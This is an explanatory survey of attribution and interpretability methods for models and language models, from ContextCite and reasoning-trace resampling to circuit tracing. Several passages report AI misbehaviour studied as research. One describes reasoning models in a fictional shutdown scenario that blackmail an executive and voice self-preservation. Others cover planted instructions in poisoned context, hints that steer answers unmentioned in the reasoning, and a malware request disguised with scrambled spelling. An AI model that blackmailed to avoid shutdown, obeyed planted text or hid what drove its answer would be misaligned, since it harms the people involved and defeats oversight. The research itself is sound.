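Repeating the shuffles shows how much a permutation importance varies from shuffle to shuffle, but not how much it would change if the model were refitted. *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance to the Data Generating Process* (Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues, 2021) refits the model several times and includes the variation between fits in the confidence intervals.

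RuleSHAP does something similar for the Shapley values of individual people. *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data by integrating Bayesian regression* (Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel, 2025) introduced it because most existing methods for measuring the uncertainty of SHAP values treat the fitted model as fixed. RuleSHAP first uses a random forest to generate yes-or-no rules, such as "over 50 and female". It then fits a linear model to the rules and the original columns, using a Bayesian method that shrinks most weights towards zero.

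A Bayesian fit produces thousands of plausible sets of weights instead of one. RuleSHAP computes marginal Shapley values for each set, and the middle 95% of the results form a credible interval. If the interval excludes zero, Spadaccini and colleagues call the effect significant.

Using the same data to grow the forest and fit the linear model risks making rules look good because they were selected to fit those data. To reduce this risk, RuleSHAP grows the forest on artificial outcomes drawn at random around the predictions of an earlier forest.

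Spadaccini and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 participants in HELIUS, a Dutch health study, to find predictors of blood pressure and cholesterol. As a check, they added four columns of random noise, and none had a significant effect. Every real feature had one except whether a person smoked and whether they drank coffee. The model also had each person's yearly cigarette consumption, which may have carried the same information as whether they smoked, so the result isn't evidence that smoking is harmless.

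In 100 simulations at each of three sample sizes, with about 80% of the variation in the outcome due to noise, RuleSHAP flagged irrelevant features less often than two other Bayesian models, and real ones more often. Its caution made it miss a feature with a purely curved effect when samples were small. The intervals apply only to RuleSHAP's own rule-based model, so a researcher can't use the method to put error bars on the scores of an existing neural network.

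## Which parts of a prompt or reasoning trace led a language model to its answer?

A classifier returns one label, and an analyst can explain that label's logit. A language model that answers a question may return hundreds of tokens, each with its own probability. Researchers usually combine these into a single output, the probability of the whole response R given the question Q and the context C, meaning the documents supplied with the question:

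p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) · p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) · p(r₃ | C, Q, r₁, r₂) · …

To compute the probability of the original response, the analyst feeds it back into the model and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. The analyst then deletes part of the context and repeats the calculation with the same response, so the scores explain the answer the model gave.

Because contexts can be very long, the features are usually sentences, paragraphs or whole documents, which papers call sources.

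The formula also shows that each token depends on the ones the model has already written. To explain one sentence of a response, the analyst keeps the earlier sentences in place and computes the probability of that sentence alone. This can hide a fact's source. If an earlier sentence gave a date, the model can copy it from there, and the analysis may give almost no credit to the document that supplied it.

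### Causing a statement and supporting it

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this task context attribution and distinguishes two versions. Contributive attribution finds the sources that caused the model to write a statement. Corroborative attribution finds sources that support the statement, whether or not the model used them.

Corroborative and contributive attribution can give opposite results. Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1932 and closed for repairs in 1958, and the model answers that it opened in 1958. No sentence supports the answer, so corroborative attribution finds nothing, while contributive attribution finds the sentence that the model misread. Now suppose the model names the capital of France from what it learned in training, and a document also names it. The document supports the answer, but deleting it would have almost no effect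 on what the model says.

Chatbot citations are usually meant to be corroborative. Developers train or prompt a model to produce them, and evaluators check whether the cited passage supports the statement. A contributive claim, that a source led the model to its response, is easier to test because deleting the source should make the response less likely.

### How ContextCite works

ContextCite fits a surrogate model to the effects of many deletions.

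1. Split the context into d sentences.
2. Keep a random subset of them, with an even chance of keeping each one, and compute the probability p of the original response. Repeat this n times.
3. Convert each p to its logit, y = log[p/(1 − p)]. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can take any value, which suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model by minimising Σₖ (yₖ − b − Σⱼ wⱼvₖⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, where vₖⱼ is 1 if subset k includes sentence j and 0 if not.
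5. Read the weights wⱼ as attribution scores.

This method is close to LIME, except that it weights every subset equally, regardless of how much of the context the subset keeps. Equal weighting helps with repeated evidence, which leave-one-out scores miss. If two sentences both state the fact the answer depends on, a random subset omits both a quarter of the time, and the logit falls only in those cases. Without the penalty, the best linear fit attributes half of that fall to each sentence.

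The penalty λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| makes the method a lasso and sets most weights to exactly zero, so a few ablations can be enough. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used only 32 ablations. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. But a sentence can be present or absent across 32 ablations in over four billion different patterns, so two sentences are very unlikely to share one. If only one sentence matters, the logit is high whenever that sentence is present and low whenever it is absent, which identifies it.

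Two sentences mattered in the Antarctica example. The logits fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two the subset included, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also found that few sentences were relevant to a typical summary or answer, meaning that deleting one changed the response's probability by at least a factor of two. An answer that draws on dozens of sentences would need more ablations.

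### How well it works, and what it is for

ContextCite's developers evaluate it with two metrics. The top-k log-probability drop measures the effect of deleting the k highest-scoring sources:

log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q).

If the deletion lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the drop in log-probability is log 10, or about 2.3. The linear datamodeling score tests all the sentences' scores together. The analyst draws new random subsets of the sentences, adds up the scores in each, and computes the rank correlation between these totals and the response's actual probabilities. A value of 1 means the totals rank the subsets in the same order as the actual probabilities.

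Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require combining several documents, and news summaries. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a measure of similarity in meaning, and more ablations improved it further. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi, so good results for attention on one model don't always carry over to another.

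One of the three practical uses of the scores is checking a model's statements. The analyst gives the model only the top-scoring sentences and asks whether they show that its statement is correct. On 1,000 examples from each of two question-answering datasets, the model's probability of answering "yes" separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better when it received only those sentences than when it received the whole context.

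ContextCite can also help prune the context. The model answers once, ContextCite ranks the sentences by how much they contributed to that answer, and the model answers again using only the top ones. Llama-3-8B's answers improved on both datasets, probably because long contexts contain a lot of irrelevant text. But if a misleading sentence caused the first answer, pruning will keep that sentence.

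The clearest result is for poisoned context, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document to control the model's answer. In tests with handwritten and optimiser-generated attacks, the planted text had the highest score more than 95% of the time. The ranking lets a reviewer read a few sentences instead of a whole article, but it can't show on its own that an attack has happened, because every answer has a highest-scoring sentence.

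### Making the scores cheaper

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, made leave-one-out scoring more than 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts.

- **Caching.** Deleting sentence 50 doesn't affect the model's calculations for the first 49, because each token draws only on earlier ones. Reusing the saved keys and values avoids about half of the computation, and made the method 1.6 times as fast in practice.
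- **Paragraphs before sentences.** The analyst deletes whole paragraphs, then scores individual sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered most. A paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.
- **A smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes how likely the large model's response is. Sentence scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version. A 1-billion-parameter model still reached 0.88.
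- **Rescoring.** The small model picks out promising sentences, and the large model scores only those. The 8-billion-parameter model's top ten included 85% of the sentences that had unusually high scores on the large model.

With the fastest combinations, scoring a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

AttriBoT also reproduced the large model's leave-one-out scores as well as ContextCite did, with a small fraction of the compute. However, this comparison uses leave-one-out scores as the correct answer, whereas ContextCite estimates a sentence's average effect over many subsets. Like leave-one-out, AttriBoT handles repeated evidence poorly, so it may discard two paragraphs that state the same fact before it scores any sentences. It suits contexts with little repetition, but ContextCite is safer when several documents may make the same point.

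Analysts who can run a backward pass can avoid repeated deletions altogether by using Layer-wise Target Propagation.

### Scoring a token with the model's own probabilities

A sentence score can't show that a single word or label changed an answer. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, score each token of a prompt x by comparing the response's probability with and without knowledge of that token:

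Aᵢ = log p(R | x) − log Σₜ p(t | rest of x) · p(R | x with t in place of xᵢ).

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. This conditional version of absence is hard to estimate for tabular data, but a language model already contains a distribution over text. The model only predicts from left to right, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to account for the later tokens. They multiply the probability of t after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens after t, then rescale the products to sum to one.

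The formula limits how high a predictable token can score. The actual token is one of the terms in the sum, so Aᵢ can't exceed −log p(xᵢ | rest of x). If the rest of the prompt makes a token 90% certain, its score is at most 0.11, even if replacing it with any other token would ruin the answer. In the experiments, most near-zero scores belonged to predictable tokens. The score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, so a low score doesn't mean the token is safe to change.

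In one experiment, the scores helped to repair a prompt. The prompt gave Llama-3.2-1B a text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. The model's reply was muddled. The fragment "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, meaning that plausible replacements made that reply more likely on average. The model's top replacement was "entence", as in "Sentence". Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer of 1997, and so did changing it to the non-word "Passentence".

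Shilpika and colleagues tested only seven prompts, on eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and did not measure how often such repairs work. The exact calculation also takes a lot of compute, because it requires the response's probability for every possible replacement at every position.

### Passing credit back through a reasoning trace

Many models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer may then depend mostly on intermediate results in the trace and only slightly on the original question. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations), a method that passes the credit for those intermediate results back to the prompt.

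CAGE starts with any existing attribution method and applies it to each generated sentence, scoring the prompt sentences and all earlier generated ones. It replaces negative scores with zero and rescales the rest so that each generated sentence's incoming scores sum to 1. The results form a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, unlike graphs of features inside the network. If A is the table of these direct influences, the total influences are

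Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers direct influence, the second covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on.

Suppose a prompt says that Ann has three boxes of four pens and gives away five pens. The model writes "Ann starts with 12 pens", then "She has 7 left". The boxes get all the credit for the model's first sentence. For the second, the first sentence gets 0.6 of the credit, the pens given away get 0.3 and the boxes get 0.1. A method that counts only direct influence therefore gives the boxes a third as much credit as the pens given away. CAGE also counts the boxes' influence through the first sentence, which adds 0.6 × 1 and brings their total to 0.7.

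CAGE rescales the credit for each generated sentence so that it always sums to 1 over the prompt, even if the model took the answer from its training and ignored the prompt. ContextCite can give every source a score near zero in that case. CAGE also excludes negative scores, so it can't show that a sentence counted against the answer. Walker and Ewetz kept both restrictions because negative scores can cancel or grow unstable as they pass through the graph, and because relaxing either restriction made the explanations less faithful. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not a picture of the model's internal calculations.

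One test of CAGE used maths problems with irrelevant sentences added, and measured the fraction of original sentences that received close to an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better than direct-only scoring in 17 of 20 comparisons, which covered five underlying attribution methods and four Llama and Qwen models. With sentence deletion as the underlying method, CAGE raised this fraction from 0.26 to 0.44 on Llama 3 8B, so most of the original sentences still fell outside the expected range. The measure also assumes that every original sentence matters equally, which won't be true of every problem.

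The faithfulness tests replaced prompt sentences with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked the probability of the original output. A faster fall means the highest-scoring sentences mattered more to the output. CAGE did better in all 80 comparisons in its main results, which also covered a fact-listing task and questions about long documents. Gains averaged 16% on maths and 11% on the other two tasks, though some were tiny. These results are consistent evidence that indirect credit improves an existing method, but Walker and Ewetz did not compare CAGE with ContextCite or other surrogate methods.

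### Resampling from one sentence onward

CAGE treats the trace as fixed, but a reasoning model usually picks its words partly at random and could have reached the same answer through a different trace. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measures a sentence's importance by letting the model continue without it.

For sentence Sᵢ, they generate 100 continuations that start just after it and 100 that start just before it. In the second set, the model writes a new sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ. They discard cases where Tᵢ means much the same as Sᵢ, then compare the final answers:

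importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A)].

A is the final answer with the original sentence, A′ is the answer after a replacement, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from", according to a separate network that compares sentences. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and increases as the distributions become more different. If the model answers "20" in 80% of continuations without the sentence but in only 10% with it, and "19" in the rest, the importance is about 1.4.

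An older approach interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer immediately. The forced answer often changes after a calculation, which suggests that calculations matter most. But a calculation may follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, and forcing an answer right after the plan leaves the model no chance to carry it out.

Resampling gave the most importance to sentences that set out a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those in which the model reconsidered an earlier step. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less, although they made up over half of the sentences. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the first digit needs only three bits. Its chance of reaching the right answer fell until sentence 13, where it decided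 to convert the number to decimal first. The chance then rose sharply, and the model eventually answered 19. Forcing the model to answer immediately did not reveal this turning point.

The finding comes mainly from one 14-billion-parameter model and 20 traces on ten maths problems. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, because resampling reveals little if the answer never changes. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. These effects agreed weakly with the resampling results in 19 of 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because resampling includes indirect effects that the attention test leaves out.

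### When a deleted idea comes back

Replacing a sentence in a reasoning trace once can seem to have little effect, even if its idea is essential, because the model may write the same idea a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by following the idea through the rest of the trace.

They remove the sentence, generate a continuation and look for the closest match to it. If the match is close enough, they resample from that point and search again. The number of times the idea comes back is its resilience. The revised measure of importance then uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears:

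importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)].

They applied it to a fictional scenario in which an AI system manages a company's email, learns that it will be shut down, and discovers that the executive responsible is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they analysed 20 traces that ended in blackmail. All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important on the original measure, but on the revised one plans seemed more important than other sentences, and statements about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. Those statements also disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling, the fewest of any category.

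Macar and colleagues conclude that sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" were probably rationalisations that didn't drive the decision. They add that the method examines only text, so it can't rule out self-preservation represented inside the network. The revised measure gives plans high importance partly because a trace that never includes a plan to blackmail will, almost by definition, rarely end in blackmail.

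Researchers have also tested reasoning by inserting handwritten sentences. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten doubts or ethical objections barely changed the blackmail rate, whereas sentences resampled from the model at the same point reduced it by up to 100% for some kinds of sentence. Text that didn't fit the model's earlier reasoning often had little effect on what followed. Handwritten edits can therefore understate a sentence's effect, although in maths problems they redirected the reasoning more often than resampled sentences did.

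### Influences that the trace never mentions

A part of the prompt can influence the reasoning, and through it the answer, even if the reasoning never mentions that part. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They selected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first i sentences of the trace, and had the model finish it 100 times.

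The model gave the hinted answer more often as researchers kept more of the trace. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at any one sentence. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. In such cases, researchers can easily identify the hint as the cause by deleting it, but no single sentence in the trace accounts for most of its effect.

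The same approach can show how a name affects a hiring decision. Qwen3-8B judged résumés that were identical except for a name that suggested the candidate's gender and ethnicity. Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version, resampled each trace once from every sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision. In a comparison of Black female and White male names, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect on the decision.

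Resampling takes a lot of compute. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 144 sentences, the average in *Thought Anchors*, needs about 14,400 continuations, not counting any repeated removals. Macar and colleagues consider resampling more suitable for studying a model offline than for monitoring one in use.

### Models that return only text

ContextCite, AttriBoT and probabilistic token attribution all need the probability of a chosen response, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Resampling doesn't need probabilities, but it needs an interface that shows the reasoning and can continue a partly written trace. If an interface returns only text, an analyst can still delete prompt sentences, ask for new answers and measure how closely they match the original answer. LIME can work this way, but it needs many queries for every prompt.

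*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) moves these queries to a training stage. Its method, ESCI, collects prompts and responses from the target model and trains a small network to give each pair a number, called its energy, that is low for genuine pairs and high for mismatched ones, such as a response paired with part of another prompt. ESCI then uses this network to train a second one, the interpreter, to select the prompt sentences that best fit a chosen response sentence. Training also penalises the interpreter for leaving out relevant sentences and for selecting too many.

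Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries, after which explaining a new prompt takes none. The LIME version in the comparison used 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total when there are more than 20 prompts to explain. If LIME used 100 queries per prompt, that threshold would be 200 prompts.

To measure faithfulness, Rezaee and colleagues asked the target model to write short biographies from lists of facts. They measured how well a target sentence was preserved when the model received only the selected facts, then subtracted the result for when it received only the other facts. A faithful selection should give a large positive difference. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B under three measures of preservation: whether the new text implies the sentence, whether it contains a sentence with similar meaning, and how likely the model is to write the original sentence.

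| Method | Implied by the new text | Similar meaning | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words between facts and output | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

ESCI clearly beat random selection, and on Llama it also beat the model's own explanations. But it was less faithful than text-only LIME on all three measures, and far less faithful than simple word matching on two of them. On Gemma-2-9B, the model's own explanations beat ESCI on the first measure, 0.289 to 0.228. Word matching benefits from the biographies mostly restating facts from the prompt, and would probably do worse on freer writing.

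Rezaee and colleagues describe their attributions as observational, not causal. The interpreter learns which prompt and response sentences tend to go together, but doesn't test whether deleting a prompt sentence would change the answer. It could therefore select a sentence that supports the response but had no effect on it. An analyst with many similar prompts could use ESCI to find candidate sentences with little compute, then delete the few that matter most and query the model again to see whether its answer changes.

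## How is credit given to features inside the network?

Token scores show which words in the input affected a model's output, and internal features can show what information the model used from those words. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a small 18-layer language model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it answered "basketball". Token scores for this answer might highlight both "Jordan" and "sport", but the two words had different effects inside the network. "Plays" and "sport" activated features that raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports alike. The name activated features related to basketball, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the one for "football".

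Internal features are also easier to average over many inputs, because an internal unit has the same connections to the rest of the network whatever the input. Its average score therefore still describes a single component. Average heatmaps can mislead because the same pixel or token position holds something different in every input.

### Neurons and latents

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every attention layer and feed-forward layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. A neuron is a unit in a feed-forward layer. It computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream.

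Neurons are the obvious units to score, but many are hard to interpret. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition. If a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, it may spread each concept over many neurons, so that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron.

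A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for these directions. It takes an activation vector a and approximates it as

a ≈ c + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ,

where c is a constant vector, dᵢ is a learned direction and zᵢ is that direction's strength on the current token, which is zero or positive. Each direction with its strength is a latent. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises active latents. A sparse autoencoder can therefore have millions of latents while only a hundred or so are active on a given token. Early work used very small language models, and in 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model.

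A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input. Its latents can therefore replace the layer's calculation, whereas the autoencoder's latents only represent the result.

Latents come without labels, so an analyst interprets one by reading the passages from a large dataset that activate it most strongly, looking at which output tokens it promotes, and writing a short description. The description can be wrong even in simple cases. Ameisen and colleagues labelled one latent from the dataset examples alone as a latent for sums ending in 5, but later found that it is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9.

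Latents can also be narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, although many latents promote that word. The problem got worse as they trained larger dictionaries of latents.

### Estimating an ablation from one gradient

An analyst can test whether a latent contributed to an answer by ablating it and running the model again. Repeating this for two million latents and a prompt of many tokens is far too slow. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses a shortcut to find the latents that contributed to an OpenAI model's harmful answers.

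Let a be the activation vector at one token, m the average activation over many prompts, and d the latent's direction, scaled to length 1. The loss L is the negative log-probability of the completion, so it rises when the completion becomes less likely. For simplicity, the method takes a·d, the length of the activation along the latent's direction, as the latent's value. Ablation replaces this value with its average, m·d, and leaves the rest of the vector alone. The activation therefore moves by

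δ = −((a − m)·d) d.

If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to a, a small move δ changes the loss by about g·δ. Substituting gives

ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((a − m)·d).

A positive result means removing the latent would make the completion less likely, so the latent supported it. Apart from the sign, this is gradient times input with the average activation as the baseline.

In a two-dimensional example with a = (3, 2), m = (1, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and g = (−0.5, −0.25), a − m is (2, 1), and its length along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The slope of the loss along d is −0.5 × 0.6 − 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.5. Ablating the latent should therefore raise the loss by about −(−0.5) × 2 = 1, which would cut the completion's probability to about 37% of its original value.

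For a second latent with direction (0.8, −0.6), the length is 1 and the slope is −0.25, so the estimate is 0.25. Because a, m and g are the same for every latent, each additional latent takes only two dot products after one forward and one backward pass, so the method can score millions of them.

The gradient identifies latents that could raise the completion's probability if they were active, and the second factor restricts the credit to those that were unusually active on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend scoring completions that the model itself produced. They also score two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract the second set of scores from the first to remove whatever the completions have in common.

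Many researchers replace the average with the activation from a contrasting prompt as the baseline, such as a prompt with a different name. They call the exact measurement activation patching and the gradient estimate attribution patching. Attribution patching scores every component with two forward passes, one per prompt, and one backward pass (*AtP*, 2024). *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) applied the same estimate to the connections between components.

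### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the slope of the loss stays about the same between the latent's actual value and the baseline. Suppose a completion has probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the latent's value, and that s is 6 on this prompt and 0 on average. Ablating the latent by setting s to 0 lowers the probability from 99.8% to 50%, which raises the loss by 0.69. But the loss is almost flat at s = 6, so the estimated increase is only 0.015.

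Integrated gradients corrects the estimate by averaging the slope over the whole interval, but this takes more passes. Even three evenly spaced points, at s = 1, 3 and 5, give 0.65. Relevance propagation might also correct it, since it replaces local slopes with rules for dividing up a sum.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a correction for curvature. If H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives at a, the true change is

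ΔL = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + a remainder.

They also divide the size of the curvature term by the size of the first-order estimate. A ratio far below 1 suggests the estimate is sound, and a ratio near or above 1 means curvature could change the estimate's size or even its sign. In the example the ratio is about 3, correctly indicating that the estimate is unreliable. The correction only raises the estimate from 0.015 to 0.06, because the curvature at s = 6 is also small. Dividing the move into three steps and correcting each one gives 0.53.

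An analyst can't find these errors by looking at the component alone. Zhang and Wang found that curvature in the rest of the network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Their correction takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, so they apply it only to components where the ratio of the two curvatures is high. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five-step version reduced the error by up to 82%. They estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task on models of this size.

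Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors have the same sign for most components. Given a fixed number of exact measurements, they use some on a small sample of components and add the median error to the estimates for all the others. They use the rest on the components with the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using every exact measurement on the components with the largest estimates.

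Researchers can correct an estimate of a component's average effect over many prompts of one kind by learning the estimate's typical error from a few prompts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on a factual-completion task. The method requires prompts that resemble one another. Accurate scores for single components also do not guarantee that the components together reproduce the behaviour.

### Building an attribution graph

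A ranking of latents doesn't show how they work together. In the basketball example, some latents affect the answer only by activating others. Ameisen and colleagues draw these connections as an attribution graph, where the nodes are latents and other parts of the calculation, and the edges are the effects of one node on another. Their method takes seven steps to build a graph for one output token.

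1. **Train a cross-layer transcoder.** Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. An ordinary transcoder covers one layer, so a concept that persists through ten layers may need ten latents. A cross-layer transcoder can often use one.
2. **Build the replacement model.** Replace every feed-forward layer with the transcoder's prediction of its output, and keep the attention layers.
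3. **Make it exact for one prompt.** Run the original model on the prompt, then hold its attention weights and the numbers its normalisation layers divide by constant. For every token and layer, add an error node that contains whatever the transcoder failed to predict. The outputs now match the original exactly.
4. **Compute the edges.** With those quantities frozen, a latent's input is a weighted sum of the nodes before it. The edge from node s to latent t is A = zₛ · w, where zₛ is the activation of s and w is the total weight of the direct routes from s to t.
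5. **Prune.** Add up each node's influence on the output over all paths, using the same series that CAGE applies to sentences, and keep the nodes and edges with the most influence. The default setting removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and gives up about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. **Group and label.** Combine latents that do the same thing on this prompt into one box. A prompt with the word "Digital", for example, activated three separate latents for that word in different contexts.
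7. **Intervene.** Change a group's activations in the original model and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts.

Step 4 makes the edges simple to interpret. Suppose latent t receives 1.5 from an earlier latent (an activation of 3 times a weight of 0.5), 0.4 from a token's embedding and −0.2 from an error node. These three edges add up to exactly t's input, 1.7. The latent takes the value 1.7 if its threshold is 1, but stays at zero if its threshold is 2.

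Like CP-LRP, this method freezes the attention weights, so it has the same drawback. The graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest published graphs shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Two-digit addition has only 10,000 problems, so Ameisen and colleagues could run them all and plot which ones activate each latent.

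On the tokens for the two numbers being added, some latents respond to the exact number, some to its last digit and some to its approximate size. At the equals sign, the information follows parallel paths. On one path, a latent for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a latent for sums ending in 5. On another, latents for numbers near 30 and near 59 activate one for sums near 92. The paths meet in latents for sums ending in 95, which promote the answer. Almost no latent represents the full solution until the last few layers.

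The intermediate latents, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", are necessary because a latent adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold. A latent that detected "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But those two problems contain the same four digits as 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so the latent would also be active for at least one of the latter, even though neither sums to 5. The network therefore has to detect particular pairs of digits first and then combine the pairs that have the same sum.

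To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set each group of latents to the negative of its original value, a stronger change than ablation. When they did this to the latents for 36's last digit, the whole last-digit path weakened, while the path for approximate size was mostly unaffected. The model then answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit was still right, and adding the 9 to itself would explain the 8. The same explanation fails for the other number, though. When they inverted the latents for 59's last digit, the model answered 91, but 6 + 6 would give a 2. The experiments support the separation into two paths better than they support any exact account of what happens when one path fails.

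Token scores could only have shown that the answer depends on both numbers.

### How closely the graphs match the model

The transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The Claude 3.5 Haiku transcoder had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. Without error nodes, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only prompts the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

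Error nodes make the replacement model's outputs match the original's on the prompt being studied, but the replacement can still compute them in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues therefore ablated latents in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. When they made the same changes in both models, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the effects diverged more in size than in direction. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of cause and effect than for long ones.

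The checks on individual graphs are also coarse. They usually change several latents at once, and the experimenters choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect.

A cross-layer transcoder can itself make the graph differ from the original model's computation. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, while one built with a cross-layer transcoder merged them into latents in the first layer. The merged graph is shorter and easier to read, but if the original model builds up "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" gradually, with each strengthening the other, the graph omits that process.

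Some prompts produce graphs that explain very little. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them, and the graph didn't show the source of the model's refusal.

The graphs also include only active latents, although the answer can depend on a latent being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" latents, which other latents suppress when the question is about a familiar person. To explain why the model invents a fact about an unfamiliar person, an analyst has to find out why those latents were off. Ameisen and colleagues found the "can't answer" latents by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin". An analyst without a good guess about what to compare would have to search tens of millions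 of inactive latents.

### Explaining where the model attended

Frozen attention causes the most serious gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "B" when a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War lists 1945 as option B. The original graph traced the answer to the token "B" in the question. This trace is correct but useless, because it leaves out how the model identified B as the right option.

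Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill in this step. An attention layer consists of many separate units called heads, each with its own queries and keys. Before softmax, a head's score for two tokens is the product of one token's query and the other's key. If the analyst writes both tokens' activations as sums of latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs of latents:

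score = Σᵢⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ W d′ⱼ) + terms for constants and errors,

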